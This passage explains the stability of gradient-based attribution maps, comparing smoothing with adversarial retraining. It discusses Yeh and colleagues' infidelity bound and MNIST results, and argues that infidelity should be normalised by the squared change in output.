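Retraining can still stabilise a map when averaging cannot. In the two-variable example, the gradient changes at a constant rate, so averaging it over symmetric noise gives back the original map, and with k = 10 a shift of 0.1 in x₂ rotates the smoothed map by 45°. Averaging removes only variation at scales smaller than its radius. Training that lowers k to 1 cuts the rotation to 6° and reduces the squared error in the infidelity example by a factor of 100. More generally, Yeh and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gradient's infidelity that grows with the square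 of the largest Hessian norm nearby.

In their MNIST experiment, PGD training reduced infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36 for gradient times input and from 1.78 to 0.21 for integrated gradients. These drops are weaker evidence of a benefit than they seem, because infidelity is measured in squared units of the output. A network whose outputs change half as much has a quarter of the infidelity, even if its maps are no better. The lowest infidelity any map could achieve in this test also fell, from about 0.46 to 0.06. The infidelity of gradient times input was about five times that minimum before adversarial training and six times afterwards. Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in the output would make the two networks comparable.
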